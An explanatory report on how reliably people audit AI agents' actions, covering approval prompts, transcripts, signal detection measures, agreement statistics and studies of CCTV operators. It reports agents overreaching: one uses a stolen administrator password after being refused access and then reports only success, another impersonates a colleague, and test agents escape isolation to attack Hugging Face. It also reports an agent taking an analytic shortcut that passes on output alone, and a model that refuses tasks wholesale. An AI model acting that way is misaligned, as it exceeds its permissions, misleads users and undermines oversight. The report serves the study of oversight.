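# How reliably people can audit the actions of AI agents

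## What does a person who audits an AI agent's actions do?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, looking things up on the web and sending messages. The user states a goal in ordinary language and the agent works out the steps. Auditing an agent means checking its actions, as they happen or from a stored record, and judging whether it should have taken them. Auditors range from an office worker who clicks "allow" on a pop-up to a security team that reads logs after a break-in.

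Agents need more auditing than chatbots did because an agent's mistake can delete a folder, while a chatbot's mistake produces a bad paragraph that the reader can ignore. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, identifies the ability to act on other systems as what separates agents from earlier generative AI, and dates the sharp rise in their deployment to 2025. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, adds that a user who hands a task to an agent also hands over the decision about how to do it. The auditor therefore has to check both whether each step worked and whether it was an acceptable way to proceed.

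### Tool calls and transcripts

An agent combines a large language model, the kind of text generator behind chatbots, with ordinary software that can carry out actions. The model produces only text, and some of that text is a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to run or a file to open. The software executes the call and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then produces its next message, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the run reaches a limit.

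A *transcript* is the stored record of a run. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, a transcript starts with one message describing the agent's role and another stating the task. The model's messages then alternate with the outputs of its tools. Each model message can include reasoning, commentary, and a tool call. The *action stream* is the sequence of actions as a reviewer sees it, either live or in the log.

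In an invented example, the accountant at a small firm asks an agent to find out why the monthly sales report leaves out the Leeds branch, and to fix it.

1. List the files in the reports folder.
2. Open the script that builds the report.
3. Run the script. It stops with a warning about an unknown branch code, 14.
4. Search last year's reports for code 14. No result.
5. Try to read the table of branches in the company database. The database refuses, because the agent's account lacks permission.
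6. Take the administrator password from a settings file in the IT manager's folder and read the table with it. Code 14 is Leeds.
7. Add code 14 to the script.
8. Run the script again and tell the accountant: "Fixed. Leeds now appears in the report."

Line 6 is the suspicious one, because nobody gave the agent that password and the database had just refused it access. This is *overreach*, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Agents routinely open settings files, so a reviewer who saw line 6 without line 5 might well let it through. The accountant reads only the last line and learns only that Leeds is back.

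Real runs are longer and messier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses one from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, so a reviewer would have needed to find those two.

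Both came well before the run visibly failed, and this may be typical. Across 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run, with the visible symptom usually much later. A language model did the labelling, so the figure is provisional. If it is roughly right, an auditor who starts reading at the visible failure will often have to read a long way back to find the original fault.

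### Before, during or after the action

A person can step in at three points, and what remains preventable is different at each.

An *approval prompt* stops the agent before an action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. That person is usually the user, but in a company it may be a specialist. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment in which the agent only recommends actions on live computer systems, and engineers execute them. Approval prompts are the only form of review that can stop the action being reviewed. If the accountant refuses line 6, the agent does not use the administrator's password. An approval prompt helps only if people sometimes refuse, and if it contains enough information for them to know when they should.

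Watching live means following the stream as the agent works, with a button to pause or stop the run. Again, the watcher is often the user, though an employer can assign someone else. A watcher who catches line 6 is too late for the password but can still stop the agent before it changes the script. This work is different enough from answering approval prompts to treat separately, although Passi and Singh count the prompts as part of live monitoring. A prompt pauses the agent and shows the person when to decide, while a watcher has to notice unprompted that something needs stopping. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a legal account that makes much the same distinction, between a human "in the loop", who approves outputs, and a human "on the loop", who monitors and may intervene.

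Some auditors read an agent's log after the run has ended. Developers do this to find out why a task failed, and firms bring in subject experts to check the work. Safety testers and security staff also read logs. They are all too late to stop anything the agent did during the run, but they can change the administrator password, withdraw a result before anyone relies on it, and limit what the agent can access next time.

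Some faults are hard to find without checking the steps an agent took. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary lab work. One task used video of fruit flies under a small light. The agent had to average each fly's speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the team's tolerance, so it passed on output alone. When the researchers went through the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly, the one with the most tracking data, to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

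Another task from the same laboratory suggests what a person watching an agent live might check. The agent had to label each moment of a walking fly's leg movement as "on the ground" or "in the air". The researcher's quick check was to plot the left and right leg tips, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. But the plot can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame, because one of the programming languages involved counts from zero and the other from one. The code still runs without an error. The team did not watch its agents continuously, but ran them and examined the results afterwards. These cases come from one laboratory and were chosen because they are instructive, so they don't show how often such faults occur or how often people miss them.

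Before a run starts, the reviewer also gives the agent instructions, blocks its access to certain folders, and decides which actions will need approval. Passi and Singh call this steering. These settings determine how much the reviewer will see later and how often a prompt will interrupt them, although there is nothing to audit until the agent acts.

Passi and Singh argue that an effective reviewer needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have some control over it, and be able to intervene in time. In the products they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention, adding pause buttons and confirmation prompts, and much less into helping people understand what they were confirming. A pause button gives users control only if they can tell when to press it, though OpenAI told users "you're always in control" when it announced an agent mode for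 ChatGPT in 2025. Passi and Singh warn that users who can't tell when to intervene mainly serve to take the blame.

### Hit, miss, false alarm, correct pass

In every form of review, the reviewer either flags something or lets it pass, and it is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. In the sales example, flagging line 6, which is harmful, is a *hit*, and letting it pass is a *miss*. Flagging line 3, where the script only stopped with a warning, is a *false alarm*, and letting it pass is a *correct pass*.

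The consequence of missing a harmful action depends on when the review takes place. At an approval prompt, the action goes ahead, while in a later review of a log, the auditor may fail to notice that a password was exposed and needs to be changed. False alarms also cause problems, because each one stops harmless work or sends someone to investigate a problem that doesn't exist, and people use agents so that they don't have to attend to every step.

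A reviewer can judge one action, a whole run, or only the finished output, and whether the review counts as correct can depend on which. Someone who approved the fruit-fly result was right if the question was whether the numbers were correct, but wrong if it was whether the agent had done the analysis properly.

### How much there is to read

A person can check an eight-line run in a minute, but some runs are much longer. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents were asked which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an assumed pace for ordinary prose, reading the log to check the two city names in the answer would take half an hour.

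Testing organisations have thousands of such logs. For one case study, the UK AI Security Institute ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long, and many exceeded 10,000 words. At 240 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes just under 42 minutes to read. If every transcript were that long, the whole set would take one person about 4,400 hours, or more than two years at forty hours a week, with no time to reread anything or take notes. Both the length and the reading speed are rough estimates. Some transcripts were shorter, but a good part of the text is code and command output, which takes longer to read than ordinary prose.

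The institute's staff read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks by hand, then used keyword searches and a second language model to look for the same features more widely. While reading by hand, they found that one model kept refusing the tasks. A count then showed that in about 30% of its runs, the model had done almost nothing but refuse, for some 800 messages at a time. Judging by the success rate alone, they could have assumed that the model had tried the tasks and failed.

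A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). By the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, one person would need 52 hours to read a million tokens.

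So the investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of model access, and checked what they could by hand. The investigators say the agents' analysis was often unreliable. It was also well over a thousand pages long, and someone had to read it.

### Why institutions count on people anyway

Law and industry both still rely on human reviewers. In Europe, the central provision is *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Under the article's fourth paragraph, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the overseer must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports instead of checking it.

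Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under the rule, while one that sorts a family's photographs would not. Private users have no duty of oversight. According to the legal account in Langer and colleagues' report, the Act also requires oversight during use, by someone with the power to stop the system or override its output. On that reading, reviewing a log weeks later would hardly be enough by itself.

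Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, delayed it. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to specify how companies can comply. The Act's more general duty to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems already applies.

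Companies already have people check their agents' work, without waiting for the law to require it. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025, and 74% of those who said how they evaluate their deployed agents relied on people (subject experts, staff or end users) to check whether outputs were correct. Only 31 answered that question, many of them probably from the researchers' own professional networks, and the researchers caution against reading their figures as fixed rates. The question was also about outputs, and checking an output involves less than auditing the actions behind it. On a separate question, 68% of 60 respondents said their agents run for at most ten steps before a person steps in.

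Interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check than most other work agents do, because a developer can compile and test it and soon know whether it runs. Most other work has no such test. For example, one team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, and a mistake there comes to light much later, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient. The team has a second model score each answer, then sends the doubtful ones to human experts, along with a random sample of those that scored well.

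## How can one tell whether a reviewer is reliable?

People use "reliable" for three properties of a reviewer. *Accuracy* is how often the reviewer's judgments match the truth about which actions were harmful. *Agreement* is how often two reviewers give the same answer about the same action. *Consistency* is how often one reviewer gives the same answer when shown the same action twice. Firms want accuracy, but agreement and consistency are much easier to measure because measuring them doesn't require knowing the right answer.

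Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose a firm shows three reviewers line 6 of the sales example, the stolen password, without the refusal in line 5. All three let it pass, and they do so again when asked a month later. Their agreement and consistency are both 100%, but they have all missed the overreach. A fourth reviewer would probably miss it too without seeing line 5. Reviewers who learned the job from the same checklist can similarly share a blind spot.

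Low agreement between reviewers is more informative than high agreement, which doesn't guarantee that either reviewer is accurate. When two reviewers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of actions, their error rates add up to at least 20%.

Showing a reviewer the same actions twice helps to show whether their errors are systematic or random. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions may never recognise the type that makes up the other 20%, in which case a second viewing would give the same answers and catch nothing new. Alternatively, the reviewer may have an 80% chance of noticing any given harmful action, depending on alertness and luck. The two answers would then match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Counting an action as caught if either viewing flags it would raise the share caught to 96%, but would also produce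 more false alarms.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may catch many harmful actions because they can tell harmful from harmless, or because they flag nearly everything. A single accuracy score mixes the two, but *signal detection theory*, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates them. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the theory's central idea to Gustav Fechner's writing on sensation in 1860. Someone who compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram weight many times will occasionally judge the lighter one to be heavier. According to the theory, the lighter weight really did feel heavier because the nervous system is noisy, so the person wasn't just guessing.

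An action in a log likewise leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful actions leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so a few harmless actions look worse than a few harmful ones. The reviewer has to settle how strong the impression must be before they flag, and that level is the *criterion*, c. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

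d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2.05. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A positive c means the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before flagging an action, and a negative c means they flag readily.

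Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05, d′ is 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9, and c is about 0.6. The firm then complains about false alarms, and the reviewer becomes stricter about what to flag until the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%. If d′ stays at 2.9, z(H) is 2.9 − 3.09, or about −0.19, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 42%. The reviewer now misses more than half of the harmful actions, despite being as able as before to tell them from harmless ones.

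Percent correct can differ between two people who are equally good at telling old items from new ones. In an example of Wixted's, two people study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from among 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98% and mistakes 50%. The first person scores 84% correct and the second 74%, but d′ is about 2.0 for both because the second person's memory is just as good and they only say "old" more readily.

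The example also shows why a test needs harmless items. Somebody with no memory who says "old" every time would score 100% if the test contained only old faces, and Wixted says researchers still make this mistake surprisingly often. Likewise, a reviewer who flags everything would get full marks on a drill containing only harmful actions.

Small tests are more likely to produce a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, and neither formula works at those rates because z has no finite value. The usual fix is to assume half an error, so that 25 hits out of 25 count as 98%. This makes the calculation possible, but estimates from small tests are still uncertain. If a reviewer catches eight of ten harmful actions, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 45% and 97%.

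Experiments suggest that a reviewer's criterion can change independently of their sensitivity in practice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others got help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was there, and their criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, so an evaluation that measured only accuracy would have missed the difference in criterion.

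People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to where they set the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices to this kind of shift. That is a strong conclusion to draw from lay participants who did 20 word puzzles each. If it held for people who review agents, hiring better experts would not prevent the shift.

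AI reviewers may also become more or less inclined to reject a recommendation depending on how it is explained. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject an assistant's recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The explanations ranged from none at all to a long account of how carefully the assistant had checked its work. The models caught over 99% of the errors whatever the explanation, but with longer accounts the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

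Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion. That may be right, but with hit rates so close to 100%, it's hard to rule out that the model also lost sensitivity. If it started at the pooled hit rate of 99.3%, its sensitivity (d′) stayed constant only if its hit rate rose above 99.99%, and a test built on 19 tasks can't measure a difference that small.

### When harmful actions are rare

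Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful (a base rate of 0.1%). The reviewer with an 80% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate will flag 8 of the 10 harmful actions, along with about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the flags are real. The stricter version of the same reviewer misses more harmful actions, but a much larger share of its flags are real.

| | Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | Harmless actions flagged, of 9,990 | Share of flags that are real |
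|---|---|---|---|
| 80% hits, 2% false alarms | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 42% hits, 0.1% false alarms | 4 | 10 | 30% |

If half of the 10,000 actions were harmful, about 98% of the original reviewer's flags would be correct, with no change in skill. The share of correct flags in a test with an even mix of harmful and harmless actions is therefore a very poor guide to the share on the job. The hit rate may not carry over either, since people tend to miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare.

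Percent correct breaks down completely here. The original reviewer gets 98% of the 10,000 actions right, while somebody who never flags anything gets 99.9%.

Two hundred false flags can be acceptable. If each flag takes two minutes to check, the whole list takes about seven hours, which is worthwhile if one of the eight real problems is a stolen administrator password. At an approval prompt, however, each of the 200 mistakes would hold up the agent. In signal detection theory, the right criterion, or threshold for flagging an action, depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do.

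The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, they would flag at least one action in about 86% of harmless runs of 98 actions, the length of the run in which the agent renamed itself "Alex Turner".

### Agreement beyond chance

Rare harm also inflates raw agreement, because two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* is the most familiar correction. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement Pe that would arise if both reviewers kept flagging at their usual rates but flagged independently of each other:

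κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two reviewers, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of 1,000 actions, with 10 in common. They agree on 98% of the actions, but their kappa is only about 0.49 because chance alone would produce about 96% agreement.

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
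| A flags | 10 | 10 |
| A passes | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 actions, so Po is 98%. By chance they would both flag 0.04% of actions (0.02 × 0.02) and both pass 96.04% (0.98 × 0.98), so Pe is 96.08%. Kappa is then 0.0192 divided by 0.0392, or about 0.49.

Studies of reviewers also use two related measures. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement among any number of reviewers, even when some judgments are missing, and works for graded ratings as well as yes-or-no answers. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in numerical scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the reviewers.

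Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is rare. If the two reviewers had each flagged half of the 1,000 actions and still disagreed on 20, the same 98% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.96. If one reviewer flags a single action and the other flags none, they agree on 99.9% of actions, but kappa is exactly 0. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a similar result from real diagnoses of personality disorders. For one disorder, a pair of raters had a kappa of 0, while their score on AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.86.

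Critics blame the way kappa estimates chance agreement. Two raters may pass most cases because they correctly see that most cases are fine, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that Cohen's formula gives them no credit for that. Gwet's AC1 does, but it can be too generous for this purpose. In the example above it is 0.98, and it would also be 0.98 if the reviewers had each flagged ten actions with none in common. When events are rare, it's safer to report the four counts so readers can see how many flags the reviewers shared.

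Kappa values from different streams of actions are also hard to compare. Suppose two reviewers both have 80% hits and 2% false alarms, and their errors are independent. On a stream where half the actions are harmful, they agree 82% of the time and kappa is 0.63. On a stream where one action in a thousand is harmful, they agree 96% of the time and kappa is 0.03. Kappa is low on the second stream because their flags rarely overlap. Each reviewer would flag about 208 of 10,000 actions, but they would share only about 10 of those flags. Their hit and false-alarm rates are the same on both streams, so it would be badly wrong to treat 0.03 as a measure of their skill.

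### Where the truth comes from

Agreement needs no answer key, but a hit rate does, and there are three common ways to get one. All of them have problems.

The tester can plant the harmful events and so know which ones the reviewer should catch. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices, and the assistant makes a planted error by recommending one that is too expensive. Since a reviewer who rejects everything will also reject the bad items, the experimenters checked why the reviewing models rejected them. In 98% of the correct rejections, the model named the requirement that the recommendation violated.

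But planted events only measure how well reviewers detect what the tester thought to plant. In this test the review that exposed the error was always on the screen, so, as Chen and colleagues say, the result doesn't measure how well people detect concealed errors. The password in the sales example would be much harder to catch if line 5 were 300 messages earlier. People may also grow more alert once they realise that someone is testing them. And to get a usable hit rate, a tester usually has to plant events far more often than they occur in real work.

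Reviewers can also be tested on cases whose true status is already on record. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart recordings from an existing dataset as normal or abnormal. The dataset's labels did not count rhythm disturbances as abnormal, so participants were told not to either, although a doctor who ignored them in practice would be making a mistake.

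For agents, the record is often what happened afterwards, such as a customer complaining or someone using the stolen password. This evidence comes late and is incomplete. Many harmful actions cause no visible damage, as with the fruit-fly analysis that got the right number by the wrong method. Refusals are even harder to check, because when a reviewer stops an action, nobody finds out what it would have done. A firm can therefore learn about some of its reviewers' misses from outcomes, but very little about their false alarms at approval prompts.

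The remaining option is to have experts decide. They can consider context that outcomes don't capture, such as what the user would have wanted, and for many agent actions there may be no alternative. But accuracy then means agreement with the experts. If the experts never saw line 5 either, a reviewer who flags line 6 will be marked as raising a false alarm. It helps if the experts judge separately before they confer, so that their disagreements are visible, and if they get more time and more of the record than the reviewers had.

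Even with a good answer key, someone has to decide what to compare the reviewer with. Schlicker and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI that was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% accurate in four successive blocks of ten recordings. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than people who judged the recordings before seeing its advice.

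Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards. The person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the person alone. These participants did not beat the AI while it worked well, and they did worse than people judging without it once its performance dropped. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI getting worse. Many of them must have overruled some of its bad answers without realising that the whole system was failing, so recognising that kind of failure is a separate skill to test.

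### Signal detection and human oversight

There is still no general figure for how reliable human overseers are. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, noted the lack of one and pointed out that people sometimes trust an AI too much and sometimes too little. In the terms used here, both could be shifts of the criterion, with too much trust making people less likely to flag an action and too little making them more likely to.

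*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) bases its account of oversight on signal detection. It argues that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. It then examines how the task, the system and the person affect both sensitivity to errors and readiness to report them. Separating the two is more useful than asking whether a reviewer is "good", because low sensitivity and reluctance to report need different remedies. Penalties for missed errors, for example, may make a reviewer flag more actions without making them any better at telling which ones should be flagged.

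*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseer as gathering cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. This can fail because a cue is unavailable, or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it. A reviewer could miss the stolen password because the log omits the refusal in line 5, because they skimmed past it, or because they thought the agent was entitled to try another way in. All three count as the same miss in a hit rate, but the firm would need to fix the log in the first case and explain its access rules in the third.

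The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, but Wixted notes that real data often don't fit this assumption. The drop in hits from 80% to 42% depends on equal widths. If impressions of harmful actions vary by a quarter more than those of harmless ones, the stricter reviewer still catches about 50%. One can avoid this problem by asking for confidence ratings and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every level of confidence. The area under that curve measures how well the reviewer separates the two groups without assuming particular bell curves.

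Confidence ratings can handle evidence of varying strength, but they don't help when the harm itself comes in degrees, which seems to me the more serious limit of signal detection theory for agents. Taking an administrator's password from the IT manager's folder is overreach. Using a password that the accountant had saved for another purpose may be, and using one from a page that the whole firm can read probably isn't. Somebody has to decide which of these cases count as overreach before any hits can be counted. Two reviewers who decide differently will disagree even if they notice the same things, and the one who differs from the tester will appear to have a worse criterion, a lower d′, or both.

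Langer, Baum and Schlicker say that an overseer has to choose a standard of fairness before there is any unfairness to detect. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy all of them at once. A reviewer could have an excellent hit rate for one kind of unfairness and miss another entirely.

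The same paper considers how to check whether a company's oversight meets Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that the staff have attended a talk on automation bias, but neither shows that the staff catch errors. Testing them on a system that makes known mistakes would show whether they catch those mistakes. Such tests require people who know how to run them, and a company might have to repeat them whenever the system or the staff changed. Small firms would struggle to pay for this. But the paper warns that without a concrete standard to test against, a company could defend virtually any arrangement as compliant.

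## Do trained surveillance operators agree more than novices, and are they right more often?

Psychologists have been comparing professional surveillance camera operators with untrained observers since at least 2004. The operators seem to agree with each other more than novices do, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. On tests with a known right answer, operators usually do no better than students, though experienced police officers sometimes do better.

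*Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 operators from Manchester City Council's control room with 33 students at Bristol University. Everyone watched one-minute clips of real closed-circuit television (CCTV) footage from ten Manchester cameras, showing places such as a car park at night, an underpass and the entrance to a nightclub. They had to look out for anything that might make them alert the authorities in real life, and push a joystick further forward as the scene became more suspicious. A head-mounted tracker recorded where they looked.

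The students saw 40 clips. The operators saw those 40 and another 40 from the same cameras, so the fairest comparison uses only the 40 clips both groups saw.

| | Students, 40 clips | Operators, same 40 clips | Operators, all 80 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suspiciousness rating | 0.397 | 0.417 | 0.387 |
| Range of ratings | 2.769 | 2.313 | 2.258 |
| Spread of gaze, as a share of the display | 22.0% | 18.8% | 19.0% |
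| Delay between gaze and joystick, in milliseconds | 580 | 1,130 | 2,180 |

On average, trained operators and novices rated the footage about equally suspicious. But at any given moment, the operators' ratings differed less from one another than the novices' did (t(39) = 3.16), and the operators were more likely to be looking at the same part of the picture (t(39) = 6.07).

To estimate the delay, Howard and colleagues shifted the gaze data back and forth in time against the ratings until converging gazes best predicted high suspicion. The operators' delay was nearly four times the students' over all 80 clips but only about twice as long on the shared half, so the estimate is rough. The underlying correlations were also tiny (−0.10 for the students and −0.07 for the operators), so gaze accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in ratings.

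Still, some of the same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern among people watching a football match. Experienced football watchers took 2,260 milliseconds to register how likely a goal was, and the others took 1,360. All of those viewers were psychology students, so occupation can't explain the result. Howard and colleagues suggest that experts look at the right place sooner and then wait to see what develops, perhaps to avoid false alarms. But if the operators waited because they had a stricter criterion, one would expect them to give lower ratings overall, and they didn't.

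### How solid is the difference in agreement?

The range of a set of ratings is normally the difference between the highest and the lowest, so it tends to be wider in larger groups, which are more likely to include someone with an extreme rating. If ratings follow a bell curve, 33 people will on average have a range about 1.3 times as wide as that of 11 people from the same population. The 33 students' range was 1.2 times as wide as the 11 operators', so group size alone could account for the whole difference.

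The difference in group size may not fully explain the operators' narrower range of ratings, because the correction for group size depends on how the ratings are distributed. If they are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the correction factor is only about 1.13, which would leave the operators slightly more consistent than the students. Drawing many random groups of 11 from the 33 students and calculating each group's range would test this, but Howard and colleagues report no such comparison.

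The gaze result is sturdier because it uses the interquartile range, the width of the band containing the middle half of the observers, which extreme individuals hardly affect. With bell-curve data, going from 11 people to 33 would widen that range by less than a tenth, but the students' range was 17% wider than the operators'. Picture size might explain some of the remaining gap. The students' picture was 27 degrees of visual angle across and the operators' was 22, and a smaller picture takes less eye movement to follow.

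The t-tests treat the 40 clips as the sample, so they have 39 degrees of freedom. They show that the difference between these 11 operators and 33 students recurred from clip to clip, but not that it would recur with other operators and students. A few erratic students would have widened the students' range on every clip.

The groups also differed in several ways besides their jobs. The students averaged 20 years old and the operators 37, and 29 of the 33 students were women, while nine of the 11 operators were men. The operators already knew these streets and cameras. They all worked in the same control room, so they may have picked up conventions from one another that operators in another city don't share.

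These results don't measure accuracy, because there was no record of which events were truly suspicious. Howard and colleagues say that there can be no objectively correct rating, even for trained operators. One viewer may be suspicious of a man loitering in a car park at night and another may not, and earlier work had found that an observer's mood can change the judgement. The University of Bristol's press release, *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, nonetheless described operators as "much more consistent at spotting suspicious events", which implies that someone had established which events were suspicious.

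### Predicting a crime

Researchers can measure accuracy with footage of events whose outcome is known. *What happens next?* (Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) used 100 scenes from British towns and cities. Eighteen led to a fight or vandalism, 18 resembled those as closely as possible but led to no crime, and 64 showed various ordinary situations. Fifty professional observers and 50 novices used a six-point scale to judge what each scene would lead to.

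In *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, Crundall and Eyre-Jackson report that the operators classified 69.5% of the crime scenes and their matches correctly, against 72% for the students. For an unbiased observer, 70% correct corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1, so both groups could predict crimes to some extent. The operators were more inclined than the students to predict a crime, but no better at telling which scenes would lead to one. Gestures and body position were particularly useful cues.

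Most of the professionals were men, and a follow-up experiment left open the possibility that women are better at the task. Troscianko and colleagues therefore could not rule out that a sex difference had hidden a benefit of experience.

Grant and Williams (2011), in *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour*, showed 24 short scenes to 12 operators and 12 novices. Half of the scenes led to an antisocial act. The operators got 55.5% right and the novices 46.5%, a gap of about two scenes per person that was not statistically significant. Jarrett (2010), in *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV*, describes the operators' score as no better than guessing. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson point out that the study's analysis tested accuracy together with many other measures, and that a direct comparison of d′ might have found a difference.

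The more accurate observers spent longer than the less accurate ones did looking at the heads of people who were alone and the bodies of people who were interacting with others. A lone person's head may show whom they are watching, and the way people in a group stand can show that an argument is turning nasty. But Grant and Williams found that professional experience did not affect where observers looked.

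Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that Troscianko's method was part of the problem. Each clip had lasted 15 seconds and then frozen on the last frame for another five. If experts have an advantage because they are looking at the right person at the right moment, a frozen frame gives everybody else time to find that person. Research on driving had found a similar effect. Experienced drivers were better than novices at predicting what would happen next when the film cut to black, but novices who could study the final frame did about as well as experienced drivers who couldn't.

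Thirty police officers, with an average of ten years' service, and 30 members of the public watched 20 clips from Nottingham. Ten clips stopped just before an assault, a theft or an act of criminal damage. After each clip, half of the participants saw a black screen for three seconds, and the rest saw the frozen last frame. The two groups had a similar d′ with the frozen frame. With the black screen, the officers' d′ seemed higher, as predicted, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

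The officers differed much more clearly in their criterion, as they were readier to predict a crime whether or not one followed. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suggest that officers may expect crimes because they see so many, or may have learned on the job that missing a crime is worse than raising a false alarm. Neither would make an officer better at distinguishing clips that preceded a crime from those that didn't.

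Experienced people showed the clearest advantage in an experiment on spotting bag thieves, which Corinne Koller and colleagues at the University of Zurich ran with the city's airport police. *Trained police can spot bag thieves before they commit a crime* (Fradera, 2016) describes how 315 detectives, police officers, new recruits and psychology students watched 12 clips. Each clip showed one to three thieves among 20 to 100 bystanders and ran in three phases of roughly one to two and a half minutes. After each phase, the viewers could name up to three suspects.

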